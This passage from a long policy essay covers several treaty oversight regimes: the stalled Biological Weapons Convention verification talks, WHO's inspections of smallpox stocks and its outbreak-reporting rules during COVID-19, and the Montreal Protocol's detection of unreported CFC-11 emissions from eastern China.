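Export controls remain one of the hardest issues. Supplier countries want to decide for themselves whether a shipment might contribute to a weapon, while many importing countries regard refusals as discrimination. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found the two sides still far apart after the August session. They argued about the same question during the protocol talks, so better drafting alone is unlikely to settle it.

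### An AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". After a quarter-century of American resistance, this seemed a major change. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. He urged other members to treat the speech as a political opening, even though AI could not solve the verification problem by itself.

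The American government published no plan and submitted no paper on the idea at the working group's December session. It held a lunchtime event on 15 December instead. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the presentation by Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. He suggested using AI to help states complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. His only comment on verification was that AI could possibly support eventual measures, and he closed with a general call for "new thinking".

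AI could plausibly help with some of this, since software can compare publications, trade records and declarations in many languages much faster than four officials can. It might have revealed a mismatch like Iraq's imports earlier. But it could only analyse the information it was given, and states currently disclose little and admit no inspectors. A government accused on the basis of an algorithm's output would also demand to know how the algorithm produced that result. The American officials avoided questions about how to keep such a system trustworthy.

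### The last five days

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but every agreed paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole text. The open questions included the role of consensus in the new mechanisms, the powers of the annual meeting, and economic sanctions. Bencini warned that if the talks failed, the process risked "imploding" and members would be back where they were in 2021. Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could cover investigations of alleged attacks and the related scientific advice.

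The working group's final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates by video that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Anything the group adopts would need approval from a review conference in 2027. Under the October 2025 draft, the new group on verification would then report to the following conference, due in 2032, 31 years after the United States rejected the protocol.

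## The World Health Organization, smallpox stocks and outbreak reporting

The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, but the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, sends inspectors to the two laboratories allowed to keep the smallpox virus. The WHO also runs the system through which countries warn one another about outbreaks. Under that system, it has no right to inspect and depends largely on what governments tell it.

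### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected. A WHO vaccination campaign stopped its natural spread in 1977, but many laboratories still had samples. In a 1975 survey, 74 laboratories reported having the virus, according to *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker, 2009). In 1978 an accident at a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected two people and killed one of them. In 1980 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, urged countries to destroy their samples or hand them over. Since 1983 WHO has authorised only two collections, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other in Russia, now at a Siberian research centre called Vector.

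WHO had no authority to check whether other countries had given up their smallpox samples. In 2014 staff at an American government facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). The government had lost track of these vials for decades, which suggests that another government could easily hide samples deliberately.

Since 1999, an international committee has reviewed all research with the live virus. Projects must serve public health and may take place only in the two laboratories, at the highest level of containment. The committee's role is officially advisory, but in practice WHO can refuse permission for an experiment, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025). WHO has less control over the collections. Russia moved its samples from Moscow to Vector in 1994 without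 asking. In 2008 Vector's director told the committee that his staff had thrown out 200 samples, which he described as dead duplicates. Nobody from WHO had watched, so outsiders cannot confirm that the samples are gone.

In 2007 the Assembly required WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years. Inspectors usually visit while a laboratory is closed for yearly maintenance, because they can then enter rooms that are otherwise hard to reach (WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*). This timing suits a safety check but would be poor for detecting secret work. Inspections have also fallen behind schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visits to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that covers the COVID-19 pandemic and the first year and a half of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

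### Keep it or destroy it

WHO's advisers first recommended destroying the smallpox virus in 1990, with a deadline at the end of 1993. They reconsidered in 1994 and unanimously gave the same advice, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011). In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a new date of 30 June 1999, but a month before that date its members authorised more research instead, under American pressure. India insisted that work with the live virus stop at the end of 2002 unless the Assembly voted to continue it, which briefly put the burden on the countries that wanted to keep the virus. In May 2002, after the anthrax letters in the United States, the Assembly extended the research indefinitely.

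In 2006, 46 African states proposed destroying the smallpox stocks by 2010, but the United States, Russia and a few others blocked the proposal. The World Health Assembly repeated in 2011 that the stocks should be destroyed but set no date. In 2024 it endorsed keeping them, and it plans to review the question by 2029 (WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*).

Supporters of keeping the virus worry most about undeclared stocks. The Soviet defector Ken Alibek said his country had produced smallpox as a weapon, and the CIA later found circumstantial evidence of hidden samples in other countries. Destroying the two known collections would not remove that danger, and it would make new drugs harder to test. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, adds that the virus alters the human immune response in ways scientists are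 only beginning to understand. Members told the Assembly that research on the virus had already helped against mpox, a related disease (WHO's *Progress reports* (2025)).

Opponents of keeping the stocks reply that the virus could escape through an accident or a disloyal employee. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that once the official stocks are gone, everyone will know that any new case is deliberate. This resembles the "red light" of the 1946 atomic plan, in which possession alone would prove a violation. The 2014 discovery weakens the argument a little, because a new case could also come from a forgotten sample. Edward Hammond, a campaigner against biological weapons, wanted governments to treat possession as a crime against humanity, according to Infection Control Today's *Should the U.S. and Russia Destroy Their Stocks of Smallpox Virus?* Governments can hardly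 do that while two of them lawfully keep the virus.

Synthesis has weakened the value of destruction, because eliminating the two collections would no longer guarantee that the virus could never return.

Destroying the virus is an irreversible decision, because a government cannot count on getting it back. Keeping it allows destruction later, so option value favours waiting as long as the research produces something useful. But an escape might be irreversible too, and each year of waiting adds to the risk. Nobody knows the annual chance of an escape. If it were 1 in 1,000, no single postponement would look reckless, but the chance over the 43 years since 1983 would be about 4 percent.

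The scientific case for keeping the live virus has narrowed. In 2018 most of the committee thought that new vaccines no longer required it, and members disagreed about diagnostic tests. Most still wanted it for developing drugs. In 2009 Tucker had proposed a compromise in which each country would keep perhaps ten strains and research would stop once regulators had licensed two effective drugs. Regulators have since approved at least two, but the research continues. The committee wants more drugs partly because the virus that causes mpox has, in rare cases, become resistant to one of them. That is a fair reason, but there will probably always be another. A deadline that holds unless the Assembly votes to extend it, as India wanted, would be a better test of whether the research is still worth the risk.

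### How the reporting system works

The International Health Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks to WHO. WHO's members rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed for about three months the extent of SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease. The older rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

A government that detects an unusual outbreak must assess whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, as the amended text published by the Council of the EU confirms. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notification. Because the 24 hours start at the assessment rather than at the first patient, a government that is slow to assess an outbreak can report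 it late without missing the deadline.

WHO may also act on press reports and rumours. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the health regulations define verification as information that the state itself provides, whereas in arms control it means that others check what a state has declared. WHO has no right to enter a country, visit a hospital or take samples. If a government refuses its help, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

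The director-general of WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. The affected country may argue against a declaration but cannot veto it, which gives WHO more independence in this decision than most oversight bodies have. WHO then recommends what countries should do, but the regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice".

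### The first weeks of COVID-19

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority warns the city's hospitals about pneumonia of unknown cause |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the cases from the authority's website and from press reports |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China tells WHO about 44 patients |
| 11 January | A team in Shanghai publishes the genome of the new virus |
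| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree; China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

WHO noticed the outbreak within a day of the warning to Wuhan's hospitals, but from public sources. The most harmful delay came after that. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 3 January, more than a week before anyone published the genome, and police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. If infections doubled every five days, they multiplied by 16 between 31 December and 20 January.

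In May 2020 WHO's members asked for a review, and the director-general appointed the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, chaired it. The panel reported a year later that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. It also thought WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people, even before there was proof. In the panel's view, the regulations constrained rapid action more than they helped it.

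The panel was at least as critical of other governments. It called February 2020 a lost month because most countries waited to see what would happen, even though WHO had already issued its highest alert. Taiwan, which is not a member of WHO, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and had very few deaths in 2020. Early information was therefore useful to a government ready to act on it, though nobody can know whether a faster warning would have contained the virus.

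The panel recommended that WHO have the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and that its experts have access to sites at short notice. Without such access, WHO has been unable to determine the origin of the virus. In June 2025 its advisory group said that China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or details about the laboratories in Wuhan.

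### The price of an early warning

Countries that report an outbreak often lose trade and visitors. Scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and South Africa reported it to WHO on the 24th. Within about two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States announced restrictions on travel from the region. South Africa's government complained that the restrictions were like punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before the restrictions began.

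The regulations allow governments to take stricter measures than WHO recommends. Governments are supposed to send WHO a scientific justification within 48 hours if their measures significantly disrupt traffic, but they face no penalty if they don't.

An example shows why a government might not report an outbreak. Suppose a health ministry finds a cluster of cases that has a 5 percent chance of becoming an epidemic. If it reports the cluster immediately, other countries impose restrictions that cost it $1 billion, even if the cluster proves harmless. If it waits two weeks, a harmless cluster disappears unnoticed. But if the cluster becomes an epidemic, the same restrictions come later, and the delay causes an extra $10 billion of damage at home and $100 billion abroad. Waiting therefore has an expected cost to the country of 0.05 × 11, or $0.55 billion, which is less than the $1 billion cost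 of reporting. The expected cost to the whole world is 0.05 × 111, or $5.55 billion.

This incentive does the most damage early in an outbreak, when the evidence is weak but a warning is most valuable. Governments can also avoid bad news by testing less, and the duty to notify does not help if nobody has tested for the disease.

Countries could agree not to impose restrictions, but few would keep such a promise in a crisis, and keeping it would not always be wise. Australia and New Zealand, for example, closed their borders in 2020 and gained time to vaccinate most people before the virus spread widely. Paying countries that report early seems a better approach. In the example, if others refunded half of the $1 billion, reporting would cost $0.5 billion and become the cheaper choice. Neither the regulations nor the new Pandemic Agreement provides for such payments.

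### The amended regulations

WHO's members amended the regulations on 1 June 2024, and the amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. In 2020 the word "pandemic" had no legal meaning under the regulations. They also require each country to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The amendments do not give WHO the right to enter countries, and its recommendations remain non-binding.

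South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, explains that amendments to the regulations bind every country that does not reject them in time, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). A few other countries also rejected them, mainly because they saw a threat to their sovereignty.

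### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

On 20 May 2025, the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty on preparing for pandemics. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

The dispute behind the annex was already under way around the beginning of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to WHO's laboratories because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the new system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments, at least half of it as a donation. This would give poorer countries a reason to share what they find.

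Negotiators missed their first deadline, the May 2026 Assembly. At their September meeting they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how to set up an advisory group (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Some delegates saw no reason to rush. One of the agreement's architects warned against further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, members said they aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

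Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that the central bargain can work. A company that refuses to share its vaccines can often get the same pathogen from another source, and it may be impossible to prove which sample it used. He proposes that governments impose the obligations when they authorise a product for sale, because companies cannot avoid that step. His objection is convincing, but his proposal would require the governments with the most valuable markets, mostly rich ones, to use their power on behalf of patients in other countries.

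### After the American withdrawal

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump announced the decision. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from its members' political influence. The first weeks of 2020 lend some support to the complaint about independence. But WHO would need more power over all governments to be less deferential to China, and the United States has rejected even the modest amendments of 2024.

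The loss of American funding had already weakened WHO. The organization cut almost 3,000 jobs, or 22 percent of its staff, in the first half of 2025, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. The United States has also left the global network that tracks changes in influenza viruses, as the Infectious Diseases Society of America noted in CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. This harms the United States, because influenza strains that emerge abroad reach it, and also other countries, which benefited from American laboratories.

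WHO's oversight of the smallpox stocks has so far continued despite the American departure from the organization. Its inspectors visited Vector, the Russian laboratory, in November 2025. They also visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026, three months after the departure, and found nothing that required immediate correction (WHO (2026)). But the United States may have lost its say in such visits. Thomas Frieden, a former director of the CDC, warned in early 2025 that Americans who wanted to inspect the Russian laboratory needed to be part of WHO, as Talk With Rattan reported.

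## The Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, requires its members to stop producing and using the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every UN member state belongs to it. Like the WHO's outbreak system, the protocol relies on governments to report on themselves, and it has no inspectors. But the gases it controls mix through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can check the reported total by measuring the air on a mountain in Hawaii, without asking governments for access.

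### A stock of chlorine

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Because almost nothing breaks them down near the ground, they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, soon loses it and reacts with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, clouds that form in the extreme cold speed up the process, and each spring most of the ozone at some heights disappears, creating what is known as the ozone hole.

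Natural processes remove about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). At that rate, which is also the decay rate in the stock example at the start, about half of any amount released is still there 34 years later. CFC-12, another common type, lasts about twice as long. A second stock, the "bank" of gas inside old foam and equipment, leaks for decades after production stops. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, cite an estimate of 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the bank in 2008, mostly in foam.

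The damage lasts far longer than the production that caused it. Levels of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000, more than a decade after the first controls. They have since fallen only about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

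### A first cut before the science was settled

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Over the next decade the predicted losses kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual global loss at about 16 percent in 1979, but at only 2 to 4 percent in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs.

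Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. Some researchers blamed chlorine, others unusual winds or the solar cycle, and the question was still open when negotiators met in Montreal. The United States wanted to eliminate nearly all CFCs, while the European Community, whose companies exported a lot of them, preferred something closer to a freeze. They compromised on a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by reductions to 80 percent and then 50 percent of those levels by the end of the 1990s.

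American research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole from Chile that month. Their measurements showed that ozone fell sharply wherever reactive chlorine rose. This largely settled the argument, but the first results came out two weeks after the signing.

Halving emissions would not have stopped CFC-11 from accumulating in the air. In 1987 the air held roughly 5.5 million tonnes of it, and natural processes removed about 2% of that, or 110,000 tonnes, a year. Emissions peaked in the late 1980s at about 350,000 tonnes a year, according to Montzka and colleagues. Half of that is 175,000 tonnes, still well above the natural loss, so the stock would have risen towards 8.75 million tonnes, the level at which 2% annual removal would match emissions. The 1987 deal would therefore have failed as a final settlement, but it required its members to review the controls at least every four years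 from 1990. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

### How the parties tighten the rules

The protocol limits each country's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Customs officers and a few chemical companies can count these amounts much more easily than anyone can measure leaks from millions of refrigerators. Developing countries with low consumption, which the treaty calls Article 5 parties, make the same cuts some years later.

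| Chemicals | Main uses | End date for rich countries | End date for Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Refrigeration, foam, spray cans | 1996 | 2010 |
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigating soil and crops | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs, weaker substitutes for CFCs | Refrigeration, foam | 2020, with a small allowance for repairs until 2030 | 2030, with a similar allowance until 2040 |

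These dates have exemptions, for example for uses that the parties accept as essential.

The parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every party six months after the official notice. Governments do not have to ratify an adjustment and cannot opt out of it. This is unusual, since even the WHO's health regulations let each country reject an amendment.

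The parties first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they cannot, they may decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries (the Article 5 parties) and a majority of the others. About three-quarters of the 198 parties are developing countries, so if everyone voted, they could reach the required 132 votes without a single rich country. The separate majorities prevent either group from adopting an adjustment without the support of more than half of the other.

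The parties have never had to use this vote. The same is true of the biological weapons convention, but there the habit of consensus has let single governments stop negotiations. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government that objects to an adjustment knows the others could pass it anyway and bind it to the result, so it has more reason to bargain over the terms. That may explain some of the difference, although the ozone parties have also had less to disagree about.

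Three panels of experts advise the parties on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals. These engineers have an interest in the outcome, but they know which substitutes work in a factory. A government that asks for an exemption has to convince them first. The panels can only advise the parties, who make the decisions and can postpone awkward ones.

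### Paying the added costs

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They had contributed little to ozone depletion and expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people, and CFCs were the cheapest way to make them. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of phasing out ozone-depleting substances, meaning what a developing country spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

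Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $600,000 of new machinery to make foam without CFCs and $200,000 of safety equipment because the substitute is flammable. The substitute also costs $50,000 more than CFCs, but the new machines save $100,000 in maintenance. The incremental cost is $600,000 + $200,000 + $50,000 − $100,000, or $750,000. If a company from a rich country owns a fifth of the factory, the Fund leaves out that share and pays $600,000.

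Seven developing and seven rich countries sit on the Fund's executive committee. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. Countries that fall behind on their commitments can lose later payments, so the committee has leverage over governments, which the IAEA and the OPCW mostly lack.

The Fund's budget is shrinking. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $335 million is left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's small administrative office. The previous three-year budget was $965 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports in *An urgent need to reduce emissions* that the United States had repeatedly called that sum too high. The unspent $335 million gives the complaint some support, but the Fund still has to pay for phasing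 out HCFCs and for the newer controls on the chemicals that replaced them.

The protocol also bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries outside it. A country that stayed out could not buy CFCs from members or sell them refrigerators containing CFCs. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank. This was probably part of why South Korea, a large exporter of appliances, joined in 1992.

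### Russia misses the deadline

In May 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would keep making CFCs past the end of that year, when rich countries had to stop. Its economy had collapsed, and it did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund because it was not an Article 5 party.

The case went to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that handles breaches. The country concerned, another party or the secretariat can start the non-compliance procedure. The committee looks for the cause of the breach and proposes a plan, and the full meeting of the parties decides on it. The meeting may offer help, issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member.

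In December 1995 the parties to the protocol supported international aid for Russia, on condition that it report regularly on its progress, and allowed it to export ozone-depleting chemicals only to a few neighbouring countries. Russia objected to the trade restriction, but the parties adopted it. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, and a group of donor governments then paid for much of Russia's move away from these chemicals. Russia's factories stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late.

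The delay did harm because Russia was one of the largest remaining producers. But a heavier penalty would probably have achieved less, because the factories had no money to convert and closing the border completely might have pushed the trade into smuggling. Russia also had little reason to hide the breach, since admitting it led to financial help. The procedure is better suited to governments that are unable to comply than to those that are unwilling. It is still used regularly, and in November 2025 the parties adopted nine of the committee's proposed decisions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

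### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for uses that release them, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. Stephen Montzka and his colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept measuring the gas at remote stations. Its concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 part per trillion a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

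The simplest explanation was that someone was releasing more of it. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes from 2014 to 2016, a rise of about 13,000 tonnes. Before accusing anyone of new production, they had to rule out several other causes:

- Winds high in the atmosphere might have changed, so that less CFC-11 reached the height where sunlight destroys it. Their simulations suggested that this could account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not all of it. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, as it would if a northern country were emitting more.
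- Old foam might have been leaking faster. To explain the figures, the share of the bank escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years, although American emissions, from a country with a lot of old foam, were falling.
- Factories might have made CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals. The authors expected such amounts to be small, and thought that most factories would capture the gas.

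After 2012, high autumn readings of CFC-11 in air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii began to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases, and researchers used weather models to trace that air back to eastern Asia. The paper concluded that the likely source was unreported new production.

To find which country the emissions came from, researchers needed monitoring stations closer to the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind carries a plume of polluted air past a station, the CFC-11 concentration there jumps for some hours or days. The team used weather data to simulate how plumes travel and worked out which emissions on the ground would best reproduce the jumps, as Dialogue Earth's *How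 we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. They found that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports a global rise of between 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes a year. Eastern China therefore accounted for roughly 40 to 65 percent of the rise. The source of the remaining 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes was unknown, because the two stations mostly detect emissions from eastern China, Korea and part of Japan, and large areas of the world had no suitable station.

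Reporters and the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11, apparently because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. Chinese authorities identified and closed some illegal production sites. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) found that eastern China's CFC-11 emissions fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 7,200 tonnes a year emitted in 2008–2012.

| Step | Date |
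|---|---|
| Emissions begin to rise | About 2013 |
| Montzka's team submits its paper | November 2017 |
| The paper appears | May 2018 |
| A second paper traces part of the rise to eastern China | May 2019 |
| Eastern China's emissions are back below their earlier level | 2019 |
| Scientists publish the evidence of the fall | 2021 |

It took about five years to discover the CFC emissions and little more than one to correct them. Global emissions had begun to fall before the second paper named eastern China as a source, so the publicity in 2018 and the Chinese inspections that followed probably did more to reduce them than tracing their exact origin did. The parties never formally found China in breach, even though the Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay it $150 million to close its CFC factories.

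The speed of the correction limited the damage. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for six years comes to 78,000 tonnes, or about 1.5 percent of the CFC-11 already in the air. If these emissions had continued indefinitely, they would eventually have added 650,000 tonnes, the amount at which the 2 percent lost from the air each year equals the 13,000 tonnes emitted. Some of the illegal gas is still inside foam in buildings and will leak out over the coming decades.

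National reports had not revealed the breach, and neither the secretariat nor the Implementation Committee had any means of checking them. Government-funded scientists outside the treaty's bodies detected it. Their atmospheric measurements have an advantage over nuclear and chemical inspections because the gas drifts across borders, so a country cannot prevent detection by refusing access. The method works less well for small releases, gas still contained in products, and places with no monitoring station downwind.

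### From ozone to climate: the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to the ozone layer. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the protocol.

Rich countries began cutting their use of HFCs in 2019 and must be 85 percent below their starting level by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 percent by 2045. A smaller group, including India and several Gulf states, starts in 2028 and must cut its use by 85 percent by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. It also reports that yearly HFC emissions would have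 almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment. The cuts should avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Ten years after the Kigali Amendment added HFCs, 175 of the 198 parties have ratified it. That is a good record, but adjustments are faster because they don't need ratification. A tighter phase-out date for CFCs bound every party within months. HFCs are better suited to the protocol than to the climate treaties because a limited number of factories make them, so governments can control the supply.

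One member of the group, HFC-23, is mostly an unwanted by-product of making an HCFC, and factories are supposed to destroy it. Atmospheric measurements show far more of it than countries report. IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, called such discrepancies one of the more contentious issues at the 2025 meeting. In November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share atmospheric data voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis. This is a weak response to a pattern already familiar from the CFC-11 case, though part of the gap may come from errors in the estimates.

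### When the ozone layer will recover

The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. It also found that the rogue CFC-11 emissions had fallen significantly since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

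The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The hole was small and closed early in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records because unusually strong polar winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA (2026) reports that it averaged 9.6 million square miles during the peak weeks. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

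It is harder to estimate what would have happened without any controls. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world in which the use of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3 percent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. That figure shows the size of the danger but overstates the effect of the treaty, since some governments would surely have acted on their own long before then.

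The largest known gap is an exemption that lets companies make ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products such as plastics. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the negotiators assumed only 0.5 percent of these feedstocks would escape and that production would decline. Production has grown instead, and more escapes than they assumed. If these emissions stay at their present level, the Antarctic ozone layer will recover about seven years later than 2066, according to *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026), a summary of the study. For every million tonnes produced, a leak rate of 0.5 percent releases 5,000 tonnes into the air, while a rate of 3 percent would release 30,000, more than twice the unexplained rise in CFC-11. The parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

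The treaty does not cover some other chemicals. China's emissions of dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* (2021). If global emissions stay at the 2019 level, Antarctic ozone could recover around five years later than it would with no dichloromethane emissions. Dichloromethane breaks down within months, so governments could still remove most of this threat quickly, but they can no longer do so for the CFCs already in the air. The treaty also does not require anyone to collect the old gas in foam and landfills, which Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) mentions as a continuing source of emissions.

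The monitoring network that would detect another breach of the protocol is shrinking. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later the parties discussed new stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South, but they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. Some governments may be reluctant to host an instrument that could reveal a breach by them or a neighbour.

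### Was ozone an easy case?

The protocol's success may owe more to the nature of the problem than to the treaty. A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Substitutes existed or were within reach. Most importantly, the United States, which used the most CFCs, expected to gain far more than it spent by stopping. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the American benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, or some 65 times the cost, compared with a return of only 3 percent of the cost in the free-riding example at the start. The United States therefore hardly needed a treaty to persuade it, and it had already banned most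 CFC spray cans on its own in 1978.

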